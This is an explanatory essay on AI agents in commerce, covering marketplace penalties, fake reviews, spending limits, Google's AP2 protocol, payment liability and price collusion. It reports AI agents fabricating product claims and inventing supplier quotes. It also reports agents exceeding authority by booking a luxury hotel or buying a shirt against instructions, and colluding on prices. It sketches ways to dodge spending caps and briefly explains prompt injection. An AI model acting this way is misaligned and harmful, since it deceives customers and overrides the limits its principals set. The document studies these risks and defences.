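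Contract law has a drawback for Amazon, because its customers are the ones who agreed to the Conditions of Use. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user is also the obvious person to sue or suspend. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on the decision alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, said users could also face claims under the hacking statutes. He worried that people could face serious legal exposure if they didn't check that they had permission to visit every service. Amazon has little wish to punish its own customers, and suspending one would not change how Perplexity or Meta designs its agent.

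The case tests only whether a platform can exclude an agent it doesn't want, because nobody accused the assistant of inventing quotes or selling worn batteries. For now, Amazon depends mostly on technical blocks. These can be effective, but employees have to keep updating them because developers can change how their agents appear.

### Setting a penalty from complaints alone

A marketplace that knows exactly who owns an agent may still not know whether its listings are true. It can't test every battery, so it relies on complaints, and some of those are mistaken. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* proposes a penalty for this situation called CARP (Complaint-driven Adaptive Reputation Penalty):

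P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

P is the amount the marketplace deducts from a seller's reputation, r, which runs from 0 to 1 and appears to buyers as a rating of up to five stars. D is the complaint rate, and τ is the rate the marketplace tolerates as noise. The constant c sets the overall severity of the deduction, and λ sets how much more severely the marketplace treats a seller with a good reputation. Each period, reputation recovers by a fixed share of its distance from a perfect score.

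A simpler rule would be a flat penalty, P = cD, but it punishes honest sellers for mistaken complaints. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, c is 1, and a seller regains a fifth of its lost reputation each period. An honest seller's reputation, r, then settles at 0.75, or 3.75 stars, where its recovery, 0.2(1 − r), equals its penalty of 0.05. A higher c would deter more liars but lower the honest seller's rating further. If the marketplace instead tolerates a complaint rate of 7.5%, the value of τ used in the study, the honest seller loses no reputation.

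A flat penalty is also too lenient on trusted sellers. The study assumes that buyers question a trusted seller's claims less, so fewer complain when cheated. Its value for λ, about 3.6, means that cheated buyers complain 4.6 times as often about a seller with no reputation as about one with a perfect record. The table below uses illustrative complaint rates of 46% and 10%, sets c to 1, and assumes that cheating misleads every buyer.

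| Seller | Reputation | Complaint rate | Flat penalty | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, top-rated | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Cheat with no reputation | 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.385 |
| Cheat, top-rated | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.115 |

Under the flat rule, the top-rated cheat loses only twice as much reputation as an honest seller. CARP separates the two clearly but still penalises the top-rated cheat less than a third as heavily as the unknown cheat, because subtracting 0.075 removes most of a 10% complaint rate. In this example, λ would have to be about 14 to make the two cheats' penalties equal. The marketplace can't easily work out the right value, since it never learns which buyers were misled but didn't complain.

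The researchers tested CARP in simulated markets where 30 merchants competed to sell products from real catalogues. The merchants ran on four older models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3. Honest merchants kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 89% under a version of CARP without the tolerance. CARP also did best at limiting the combined harm to buyers and honest merchants, whichever model the merchants used.

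The researchers told one merchant to lie just enough to escape the penalty. Its harm to buyers was 0.24 to 0.35 under CARP, but 0.52 to 0.71 under a rule that acted only when the running total of complaints crossed a threshold and triggered an alarm. The harm was greater under that rule because the merchant could keep selling between alarms.

CARP needs an estimate of the normal rate of mistaken complaints. The marketplace can take it from the sellers with the lowest complaint rates, as long as almost-honest sellers are the largest group. Among AI merchants, they may not be. Even when the researchers instructed the agents to be honest, competition led them to fabricate 63% to 80% of the claims they added, meaning that the product's record did not support those claims. If a marketplace assumed that the usual complaints about such sellers were mistaken, it would tolerate their false claims.

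#### Merchants that lose sales without learning why

The researchers tried six ways of asking for honesty, from a polite request to a checklist. Only a warning that described the reputation penalty made a large difference, and only for two of the four models. When the models were under pressure to win sales, the warning reduced fabrication to 48% of added claims for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Llama and Gemma still fabricated 72% and 81%.

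The penalty alone barely changed the merchants' conduct, and they went on inventing features although their ratings and sales fell. They stopped only when the researchers followed a drop in rating with a short note reminding the merchant to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them. The note did not mention honesty or identify the claim to remove. When the researchers also kept the reminder in the merchant's memory after the first drop, fabrication fell by about 0.6 for Llama and Gemma and by 0.17 and 0.34 for the other two models. Without the reminder in memory, merchants started lying again once their ratings recovered.

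Explaining the rule in advance changed what the merchants wrote but was less effective than the note. When the instructions explained in every round that fabrication lowers reputation, which reduces sales, merchants under the penalty described correcting themselves in 27% to 69% of their written reasons, but fabrication stayed near 0.5. With the note, they described correcting themselves in 62% to 80% of their reasons, and fabrication fell to between 0.06 and 0.31.

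The merchants lied when lying carried no penalty and stopped when it lost them sales, which the researchers interpret as honesty from self-interest. This interpretation is doubtful because the researchers also found that merchants became more honest when the note appeared every round, even if lying carried no penalty. The wording of the note may therefore explain much of the change, with lost sales mainly determining when the merchant sees it.

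The sceptic's argument holds only if agents connect a loss with the conduct that caused it, and these models rarely did so unprompted. A human shopkeeper whose rating drops after a week of false claims will probably suspect the claims, but an agent that writes each listing afresh may treat the drop as a market condition and may respond to slower sales with bolder claims. More capable models might make the connection themselves, as Opus 4.8 did when it held back from a cartel because of the risk of punishment.

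If an agent doesn't connect a penalty with what it did, the marketplace can send it a message explaining the reason, which costs almost nothing. The marketplace can also limit the damage the agent does. Under CARP, a persistent liar's reputation falls and fewer buyers see its listings, so it cheats fewer people even if the penalties never deter it. This protection depends on complaints that reflect what buyers experienced.

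### Fake reviews and linked accounts

A dishonest seller can avoid a penalty based on its complaint rate by arranging fake orders. Suppose 20 of a seller's 100 buyers complain, a rate of 20%. If the seller pays people to place another 200 orders, the rate falls to 6.7%, below the 7.5% allowed under CARP in the simulation. Good reviews from the same people also raise the seller's rating.

In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio studied private Facebook groups where sellers offered refunds to people who bought their products on Amazon and gave them five stars. The researchers tracked about 1,500 products whose sellers recruited reviewers this way. Ratings and sales rose while the recruiting lasted. When it stopped, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, especially for new products, which suggests that many of the products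 were poor. Amazon deleted a large share of the reviews, but only after more than 100 days on average, so sellers had time to profit from them.

Sellers can turn the same methods against rivals. Under CARP, if a competitor raised an honest, top-rated laptop firm's complaint rate from 5% to 10%, the firm would lose as much reputation as the top-rated cheat in the table does. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas (2016) studied review fraud by restaurants, using reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious. Restaurants with few reviews or recent bad ones were more likely to have suspicious positive reviews, and those facing more competition were more likely to receive suspicious negative ones.

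Requiring a purchase makes fake reviews more expensive. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, with those on Expedia, which accepted reviews only from people who had booked through it. Hotels with a competitor nearby had relatively more negative reviews on TripAdvisor, which is consistent with rivals posting some of them. The protection is weakest for cheap goods, because faking the purchase of a phone cable costs less than faking the purchase of a $300 laptop.

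AI agents remove most of the labour, because an owner no longer has to recruit strangers on Facebook if its agents can open buyer accounts, place the orders and write a different review for each. The agents still need payment methods and delivery addresses, which help marketplaces find accounts that look separate but belong to one owner. Marketplaces can also look for repeated behaviour. In another study of Amazon, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) found that products with bought reviews tended to share reviewers, because the same people accepted many offers. An owner that controls hundreds of buyer accounts could avoid this pattern by using each account only once or twice, but it would then need many more accounts.

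Amazon reported blocking more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023. It also reported stopping 700,000 attempts by bad actors to open selling accounts that year, down from 6 million in 2020. The fall may be a success for Amazon's identity checks, as the company claims, but it would also occur if bad actors had become better at passing them. Neither figure includes the fake reviews or accounts that Amazon missed.

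Public penalties for fake reviews can be large, but collecting the money is harder. Since October 2024, a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned the sale and purchase of fake reviews, including those written by AI, with fines of more than $50,000 per violation. In the Commission's first case over paid fake reviews on a retail website, in 2019, a seller of weight-loss pills on Amazon agreed to a $12.8 million judgment. The Commission suspended the judgment on condition that the seller paid it $50,000, about 0.4% of the total, and also paid some overdue taxes.

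### Platforms that earn money from the sellers they police

A marketplace that takes a share of each sale also earns a little from its sellers' lies. If it charges 10%, the laptop firm's false descriptions bring it an extra $4 a laptop, or $400 a month. But it risks losing buyers who blame it for a bad purchase. If each buyer is worth $30 in future fees, the marketplace loses money on the false listings once more than 13 of the month's 100 buyers leave. Even buyers who notice the worn battery, though, may blame only the firm.

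Advertising provides the clearest evidence of this conflict. In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. In late 2024 Meta had projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only if its systems rated fraud at least 95% likely, and charged other suspected advertisers higher prices. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view and that the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements.

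A high standard of certainty protects honest advertisers from mistakes, as τ does in CARP. But Meta kept collecting money from the suspects it did not ban. The higher prices it charged them were supposed to discourage them, but also meant that it earned more from each suspicious advertisement that still ran. According to the documents, the advertisements with the greatest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, which Meta expected to exceed the cost of any regulatory settlement. The four checks are supposed to make misconduct cost more than it earns, but here the company weighing the two was also responsible for enforcing the rules.

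Platforms act more firmly against conduct that threatens their own income. *Un juez prohíbe temporalmente a la IA de Perplexity realizar compras* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that Amazon argued in the Perplexity case that outside agents distort its advertising business. It also reports that Amazon blocked ChatGPT while giving its own agent, Rufus, access to the store. An agent that goes straight to the product its user wants has no reason to look at the advertisements around it. Perplexity told the appeal court that Amazon was trying to stifle competition with its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements, according to *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026). Amazon's security concerns may also be sincere, but its strong response is poor evidence that it would pursue an agent that overcharged shoppers and paid Amazon's fees on time.

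Governments can fine platforms that do too little about fake reviews. The American rule on fake reviews doesn't make a marketplace liable just for hosting them. Since April 2025, however, British law has required companies that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so. In June 2025, after an investigation begun under the older law, Amazon promised the Authority to strengthen its detection of fake reviews and ban sellers who use them to raise their ratings.

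## Spending limits and payment authorisation

A principal can limit its agent's spending before the agent acts. Platforms usually respond after an agent has broken a rule, and they sometimes profit from responding slowly.

The simplest spending limit is an account or card with a fixed amount on it. The financial company OnePay offers "spend pockets" of this kind, according to Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents*. A principal can also restrict the agent to certain merchants or approve each purchase. Browserbase, which supplies web browsers for agents, is building a control that lets an agent log in to a site and look around without buying. Such a control could have helped Ilan Zerbib, who founded the start-up Sapiom. He asked his agent to help him find a hotel in Tokyo, and it booked three nights at a luxury property without his permission.

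ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to require approval for every purchase where the settings allow it. That suits someone who buys a few things a month. If a firm's agent makes 300 purchases a month and each takes two minutes to check, approval takes ten hours, so most owners would ask to see only large or unusual payments. An agent could then split a $900 order into two of $450 to stay under a $500 approval threshold. The owner also normally sees only the seller, the goods and the price, so they would approve a good deal that the agent got by inventing a rival quote.

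### A cap on the laptop firm

Suppose the laptop firm pays $200 for each used laptop, and its owner gives the agent a card with a monthly cap of $5,000. The agent can then buy 25 laptops instead of 100. Honest profit falls from $2,000 a month to $500 and dishonest profit from $6,000 to $1,500, so the gain from cheating falls from $4,000 to $1,000. Buyers' losses also fall by three quarters.

The cap limits the harm from cheating but doesn't make honesty more attractive, because the gain from cheating is still twice the honest profit. If exposure ends the business, the threshold discount factor is still 1,000/1,500, or 0.67. The detection probability needed to deter cheating also stays at 0.11.

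A cap can also make cheating harder to detect, because fewer buyers can complain. If each buyer has a 0.3% chance of exposing the firm, the monthly detection probability is 26% with 100 buyers and about 7% with 25. At those probabilities, the uncapped firm would do better to stay honest, while the capped firm would gain by cheating its buyers out of $1,000 a month.

The result changes if getting caught has a cost that doesn't shrink with the firm's sales. Suppose the marketplace closes the account after every month of cheating, and the firm can replace it at once for a fixed $1,500. Cheating brings in an extra $4,000 without a cap, which more than covers the new account, but only $1,000 with the cap, which doesn't. Any cap below about $7,500 makes cheating unprofitable, because the agent then sells too few laptops for the extra profit to cover a new account. If the marketplace catches only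 half of the cheating, the expected cost falls to $750 and the cap has to be below about $3,750.

The owner can avoid this limit by running four agents, each with its own $5,000 card and marketplace account. Together they sell 100 laptops again, and the gain from cheating returns to $4,000. If the marketplace cannot link the accounts, it responds to complaints against one account by closing only that account, and the firm pays $1,500 and keeps $2,500. Cheating becomes unprofitable only if the marketplace closes at least three of the four accounts in the same month.

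| | No cap | One $5,000 account | Four unlinked $5,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops sold each month | 100 | 25 | 100 |
| Honest profit | $2,000 | $500 | $2,000 |
| Extra profit from cheating | $4,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| Extra profit after replacing one closed account | $2,500 | −$500 | $2,500 |

An owner also has little reason to lower the spending limit on a profitable agent. The $5,000 limit costs an honest owner $1,500 a month in lost profit, and a cheating owner $4,500. Owners mostly limit an agent's spending to protect their own money, so they will probably lower the limit after the agent wastes $3,000 on useless stock, but not after it overcharges a hundred customers.

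### What a limit on money does not reach

Most of the misconduct in Andon Labs' vending-machine tests needed no extra spending, because refusing refunds, inventing quotes and fixing prices all save money or raise revenue. A spending cap may even encourage an agent to lie to suppliers, since a lower price lets it buy more within the limit. If an invented quote cuts the price of a used laptop from $200 to $160, a $5,000 budget buys 31 laptops instead of 25.

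The effect of a spending limit also depends on whether the agent can reinvest its revenue. Suppose the owner deposits $5,000 once and lets the agent reinvest what it earns. An honest agent makes $20 on each $200 laptop, or 10% a month, and needs about 15 months before it can afford 100 laptops at a time. An agent that lies about the batteries makes 30% a month and needs about six. Under this kind of limit, cheating lets an agent grow faster. A cap on total monthly spending, whatever the balance, avoids the problem.

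An agent can also get around its spending limit by buying on credit. If a wholesaler delivers 100 laptops and waits thirty days for payment, the agent gets four times as much stock as its card allows, and the firm has to pay because its agent's contracts bind it. A two-year battery guarantee also avoids the limit, because it costs nothing on the day of the sale but commits the firm long after the month's cap has expired.

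An agent can gain without any payment, by collecting customers' personal data or by arranging their orders and records so that they find it hard to leave. It can also pass a task to another agent with its own budget, which a cap on the first agent's card would not automatically cover. At the event Newcomer covered, the investor Anish Acharya predicted that general-purpose agents would hire specialised ones.

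### How Google's protocol records permission

A spending cap on a card limits the amount but doesn't record what the money is for. In September 2025 Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records both the amount and the purpose in signed mandates. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards.

In the documentation's example, a user wants one pair of limited-edition trainers from a particular shop for no more than $200, and gives the agent an hour. If the user isn't present for the purchase, it works like this:

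1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The Checkout Mandate lists the acceptable items and shops, and the Payment Mandate sets limits on the payment.
2. An ordinary screen, with no language model behind it, shows both mandates to the user, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates specify which agent may use them.
3. The agent fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed record of what it is selling and the price, here $199.
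4. The agent signs "closed" versions of both mandates. A cryptographic code computed from the cart ties them to that purchase.
5. The user's digital wallet, or whoever else holds the card details, checks the payment against the limits and releases a payment token. The shop checks the cart against the list of acceptable items.
6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

A Payment Mandate can restrict the payees, the payment methods, the size of each payment, the dates, the number of payments and the total budget. Enforcing the budget requires a running total, so that an agent with a $1,000 budget cannot make a $200 payment after spending $850.

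AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, an attack in which text that the agent reads, such as a hidden message on a web page, gives it new instructions. So they treat every agent as a potential attacker and require ordinary, predictable code to make all the checks. A deceived agent may still choose bad trainers, but it shouldn't be able to spend $2,000 on them. This supports one point in the sceptic's argument, since a spending limit protects the user's money without relying on the agent's honesty or foresight.

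### What a mandate cannot settle

The limit is less secure if an agent can use the same mandate more than once. An agent could spend $600 by showing one $200 mandate to three shops at the same time. AP2 requires the predictable part of the shopping agent's software to prevent this. Wallets, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. Each budget also covers only one mandate, so a user who signs four $1,000 mandates has authorised $4,000.

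In one version of the protocol, the agent's provider gets the user's consent on its own screen and signs the mandate with its own key instead of the user's. If the user later denies having agreed, the main evidence of consent comes from the provider the user is accusing.

*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, AP2's technical specification, explains how to verify mandates and receipts as evidence of what the user and each company saw. It does not cover how to resolve disputes, how long anyone must keep the records, or the delegation of mandates from one shopping agent to another.

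A mandate records only the conditions that someone thought to include. A legal guide published by Mondaq in June 2026 gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching all of its user's stated preferences but leaving only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The mandate would show that the agent had complied. The passenger could still argue that the ticket obviously had to be usable, and no cryptographic check can settle that dispute.

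Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a different failure, in which a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The provider has a record of the instruction, the retailer has an order from the user's account, and the payment service has the charge. Each record is accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. A retailer that required an AP2 mandate should refuse the order, because the user never authorised a purchase, but one that accepts the agent's existing access to the account would have no reason to refuse. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of their actions, but it would not expressly require evidence linking the different companies' records.

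AP2 has no field for what an agent told a wholesaler to get a lower price. But it could help a cheated buyer, because the seller signs the contents of the cart. If the laptop firm includes "battery nearly new" in the product title, the buyer's agent receives a signed copy of the false description.

### Rules from the card networks

Visa and Mastercard issued rules or guidance on agent payments in the first half of 2026. Visa requires a company that offers such payments to register with the network, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. According to Mondaq's guide, following the rules will probably protect a company from network penalties but not from a customer who claims that the agent exceeded its authority.

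Mastercard worked with Google on Verifiable Intent, a tamper-proof record of the user's instructions that is compatible with AP2. Juniper Research analyst Michael Greenwood points out that a shop may have no such record if a purchase involves neither company. He adds that even a shop with good records doesn't know what it has to prove in a dispute. It might have to show only that it delivered what it advertised, or it might have to show that the customer had authorised the agent to buy it.

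American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by agents registered on its network, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. Shoppers with this protection have less reason to set a tight spending limit. But American Express now loses money when a registered agent buys the wrong thing, so it has a reason to be selective about which agents it registers.

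### Who loses the money when an agent overspends

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to spend at most $300 on a laptop and it buys one for $1,300. According to Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier*, when a thief uses a shopper's card, American law typically limits the shopper's loss to $50 on a credit card or up to $500 on a debit card, provided the shopper tells the bank in time. Those limits apply only to unauthorised payments, and this shopper gave the agent permission to pay.

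| Payment | Main rule | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's debit card or electronic transfer | Regulation E | The consumer, who gave the agent the login or card details |
| Consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | The consumer if the agent had authority or appeared to have it, but often the merchant if the goods were not as agreed |
| Business payment order or wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The customer, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure in good faith |

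Regulation E is the least favourable to the shopper. According to Mondaq's guide, the law presumes that a transfer is authorised if the consumer handed over the credentials, even if the agent did something the consumer never intended. The consumer can tell the bank to stop accepting the agent's payments, but that protects only against later payments. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), whose members include the largest American bank holding companies, says more cautiously that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes.

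Under Regulation Z, a credit card payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably includes payments by an AI agent that overspends. But cardholders can still dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the card issuer investigates and finds for the cardholder, it refunds the money, and in practice the merchant bears the loss.

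Buyers can also use this right against a dishonest seller, with much less effort than a lawsuit takes. If each buyer of a falsely described laptop recovers the full $300 price and keeps the laptop, 14 successful disputes cancel the month's $4,000 gain. Payment processors may also penalise or drop merchants with too many disputes. But buyers still have to notice the worn battery, and some will make false claims because they dislike what their own agents chose.

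Article 4A covers the laptop firm's bank transfers to wholesalers. If the firm's agent sends $9,000 instead of $900 and the bank follows the agreed procedure, the firm has to try to recover the difference from the wholesaler or the agent's provider.

The law is least settled between users and the companies that provide their agents. Mondaq expects courts to decide case by case, depending on what the user said, how the agent understood it and what records exist. At a conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)). At an Indian banking summit, Amazon Pay's chief technology officer, Nirav Kamdar, suggested dividing responsibility (Lukka's *BFSI Summit* (2026)). Customers would pay if they had not set adequate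 limits, and the regulated company responsible for the agent could pay if the agent broke limits the customer had clearly set. This seems sensible, because the provider can fix a fault in every copy of the agent, while a user can only lower the limit on their own.

### The banks' warnings

On 22 September 2026 six banks published principles for shopping by AI agents. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) names them as ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. They warned of more fraud, scams and disputes, and of an "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability" when something goes wrong. According to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*, their proposals include mandatory disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction and more transparency about how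 it makes decisions.

The banks also warned that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker protections. If an agent pays by bank transfer instead of credit card, its user can lose the right to dispute a misdescribed purchase. A spending cap would not prevent this, because the amount is the same either way. The user would have to restrict the agent to particular payment methods, which an AP2 mandate allows.

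In October several American banks set their own rules for customers' AI agents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup refuse to let outside agents log in with a customer's credentials. Schwab's chief executive said that the firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money. Wells Fargo allows agents at the customer's risk, and its new terms treat everything an agent does as authorised. Chase's terms from January 2027 are similar.

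The banks have a good technical reason for these restrictions. An agent that logs in with its user's password looks exactly like the user, has the same permissions and leaves no separate record, so the bank cannot set a lower limit for the agent alone. But the banks also have a financial interest in the restrictions. Agents could move customers' savings from accounts that pay about 0.1% interest to alternatives that pay 3.3% to 5%, which could cost banks $47 billion a year by one estimate. A blanket ban stops agents that would serve their users well by moving savings on request, along with agents that overspend.

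*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Black Enterprise, 2026) reports that by November, Citi and Ally Bank had joined Chase in warning customers that they might have to pay for their agents' mistakes. The retailer Target now treats purchases by agents as authorised by the customer. Such terms do not automatically override federal consumer law, so customers who receive these warnings may still have a valid claim.

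Data on disputes do not yet show how often agents exceed their instructions. *A $385B liability vacuum*, by the market-research firm NewtonX, reports that Visa handled more than 106 million disputes in 2025, up 35% since 2019. That is about 5% a year, and the figures cover every kind of purchase. Payments Dive reports that agents mostly make repeat, low-value purchases at large retailers and pay bills and subscriptions. Such payments probably cause few disputes, so even a low dispute rate for agents would be weak evidence that they keep to their limits when they book hotels or buy a firm's stock.

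## When customers cannot go elsewhere

A limit on an agent's spending protects its owner. Customers mostly protect themselves by switching sellers, but this gains them nothing if the other sellers have agreed to charge the same high price. Switching may cost more than staying if customers depend on one supplier, and it is hardly possible if a single company controls most of the market.

### How future profit holds a cartel together

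Suppose two shops sell similar refurbished laptops. Each earns $1,000 a month if they compete and $1,500 if both keep their prices high. A shop that undercuts the other takes most of its customers and earns $2,800 that month. The other then cuts its prices too, and each earns $1,000 from then on. The laptop firm's formula applies here, with colluding in place of honest selling and undercutting in place of cheating. Undercutting does not pay if the discount factor is at least

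(2,800 − 1,500)/(2,800 − 1,000) = 0.72.

A shop that expects to trade for four months or more meets this condition. The same interest in future profit that can stop a seller from cheating customers here stops each shop from cutting its price, which protects the shops from competition. The established retailers with the most reason to be honest about batteries are also the best placed to keep a cartel going.

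Shops can detect undercutting far more easily than customers can detect a false description. A buyer may not notice a worn battery for months, but software can check a rival's posted price every hour. If the rival responds within a day, undercutting brings only one day of extra profit, so the 0.72 threshold applies to the daily discount factor. Even a shop that expects to close in two months has a daily discount factor of about 0.98.

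Shopping agents that always find the cheapest laptop do not necessarily break such a cartel. If every customer buys from the cheaper shop, a shop that undercuts its rival takes almost all of the $3,000 the two were earning together. But competition then pushes the price down to cost and leaves both with no profit, so the threshold falls to 1,500/3,000, or 0.5. More sellers make collusion harder. If five shops share the $3,000, each earns $600 and could gain another $2,400 by undercutting, which raises the threshold to 0.8.

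The formula shows only that high prices can last once sellers have reached them. Human competitors often have to talk to each other to reach those prices, which leaves witnesses and documents, but pricing software may not need to communicate.

### Experiments with pricing agents

Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello started this line of research with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They had programs set prices against each other using Q-learning, in which a program estimates the profit that each price eventually leads to and revises the estimate after every round. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, even though they could not exchange messages and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. When one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually raised their prices again.

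Real shops had little use for such programs because they needed long, costly training and rivals could easily exploit them. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested agents without these drawbacks. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next round. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or that the competitor was also a machine.

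The researchers ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. In the first, they repeated that long-run profit was the goal, and in the second, they pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Under the first, the two firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would have.

The agents' notes suggest why. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so the researchers restarted the runs from earlier points and added a sentence about avoiding price wars to the notes. The agents then set substantially higher prices. They also tended to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, and these cuts faded over several rounds, much as they had with Calvano's programs.

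In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47, a monopoly price of 1.92 and a cost of 1. Customers paid 22% more than they would have under competition, and the firms' margin over cost was about two-thirds larger.

Agents can also avoid competing by selling different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of each of several products to supply, and they divided the products among themselves. A customer who compares sellers in such a market finds only one serious offer for each product.

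#### When the collusion breaks down

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* that testing matched pairs of agents exaggerates the problem, because real firms use different software and have different goals. They ran similar markets with the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied one feature at a time.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
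| Two agents that value only immediate profit | about 0% |
| One patient agent and one that values only immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with much less market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The results mostly fit the formula. Prices fell when sellers cared less about the future and when there were four or five sellers instead of two, but three sellers reached higher prices than two, though more slowly. Fish and colleagues found that impatience had less effect. When they told agents to prefer earlier profit to later profit, the average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without that instruction. A mild preference for early profit may not be enough to make an agent compete.

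The newest study, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), tests a market where competition should be fiercest, because the goods are identical and every customer buys the cheapest. Ordinary learning programs usually ended up pricing near cost. Excluding one method that often kept prices high, 20 of 21 pairings reached competitive prices after ten million rounds. One of the remaining methods, a widely used form of reinforcement learning called PPO, also moved towards competitive prices when the goods differed, as they had in Calvano's study. Other work had already found that Calvano's 2020 result for Q-learning depends on how the programs explore and whether both firms use the same program. So the 2020 finding does not hold for pricing software in general.

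Language models kept prices high even when selling identical goods, but only in some set-ups. Agents that read the full price history and chose a price every round held prices well above cost. In a set-up that was cheaper to run, the model read a summary of its own profits every 25 rounds and returned probabilities that ordinary software used to draw prices. When copies of this agent competed, their prices drifted towards the competitive level. When Bichler and colleagues paired agents with different set-ups, one agent sometimes held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both still charged more than cost. An inspector who read only the prompt and the model's name could therefore miss what determined the price.

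All these experiments fix the number of sellers, which helps a cartel. In a real market, a new shop could see the high prices and undercut them, and AI agents make opening a shop cheaper. This supports the sceptic, unless the newcomer's agent matches the others' prices.

Evidence from real markets is scarce, but a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) is consistent with the experiments. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. Adoption did not raise margins at stations without local competitors, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just improving how stations set prices.

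### What antitrust law looks for

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, such as price-fixing. If two shops watch each other's posted prices and each decides on its own not to cut, they have made no agreement, even if their customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. Courts have good reason to be cautious, because a judge can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested communicated only through prices, so Section 1 would probably not apply to them. Their owners might not even know that the agents were colluding. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said no.

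Agents that email each other a price floor, as some did in the vending-machine tests, are a much easier case. One has made an offer, another has accepted, and both messages are on record. Daniel Glad leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department. In a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, he said that software leaves investigators more evidence than a human cartel does, because every query to a pricing assistant leaves a log. He also said that a defendant's intent depends on whether a person knowingly used a system to do what they could not lawfully do directly, not on who wrote the code.

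This leaves a gap if an owner asked only for higher profit and never read the agent's emails. Contract law can bind a firm to a deal that no employee reviewed, and a civil court might treat an agent's price agreement the same way, but a prison sentence would require proof of a person's intent. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that no court has tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. In the closest case, from 2015, the poster seller David Topkins pleaded guilty, but he and his competitors had agreed on prices before he wrote software to carry out the agreement.

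Insiders can also expose a cartel. Since 1993 the Justice Department has offered leniency to the first company that confesses, so a cartel member can both undercut the others and report them. In January 2026 the Department paid its first reward to an individual informant, $1 million for evidence of bid-rigging in online car auctions. Glad expects such rewards to work well against pricing software, because engineers, data scientists and sales staff can all see how it operates. That is plausible for a large software company, but a small shop that rents its agent may have no such employees.

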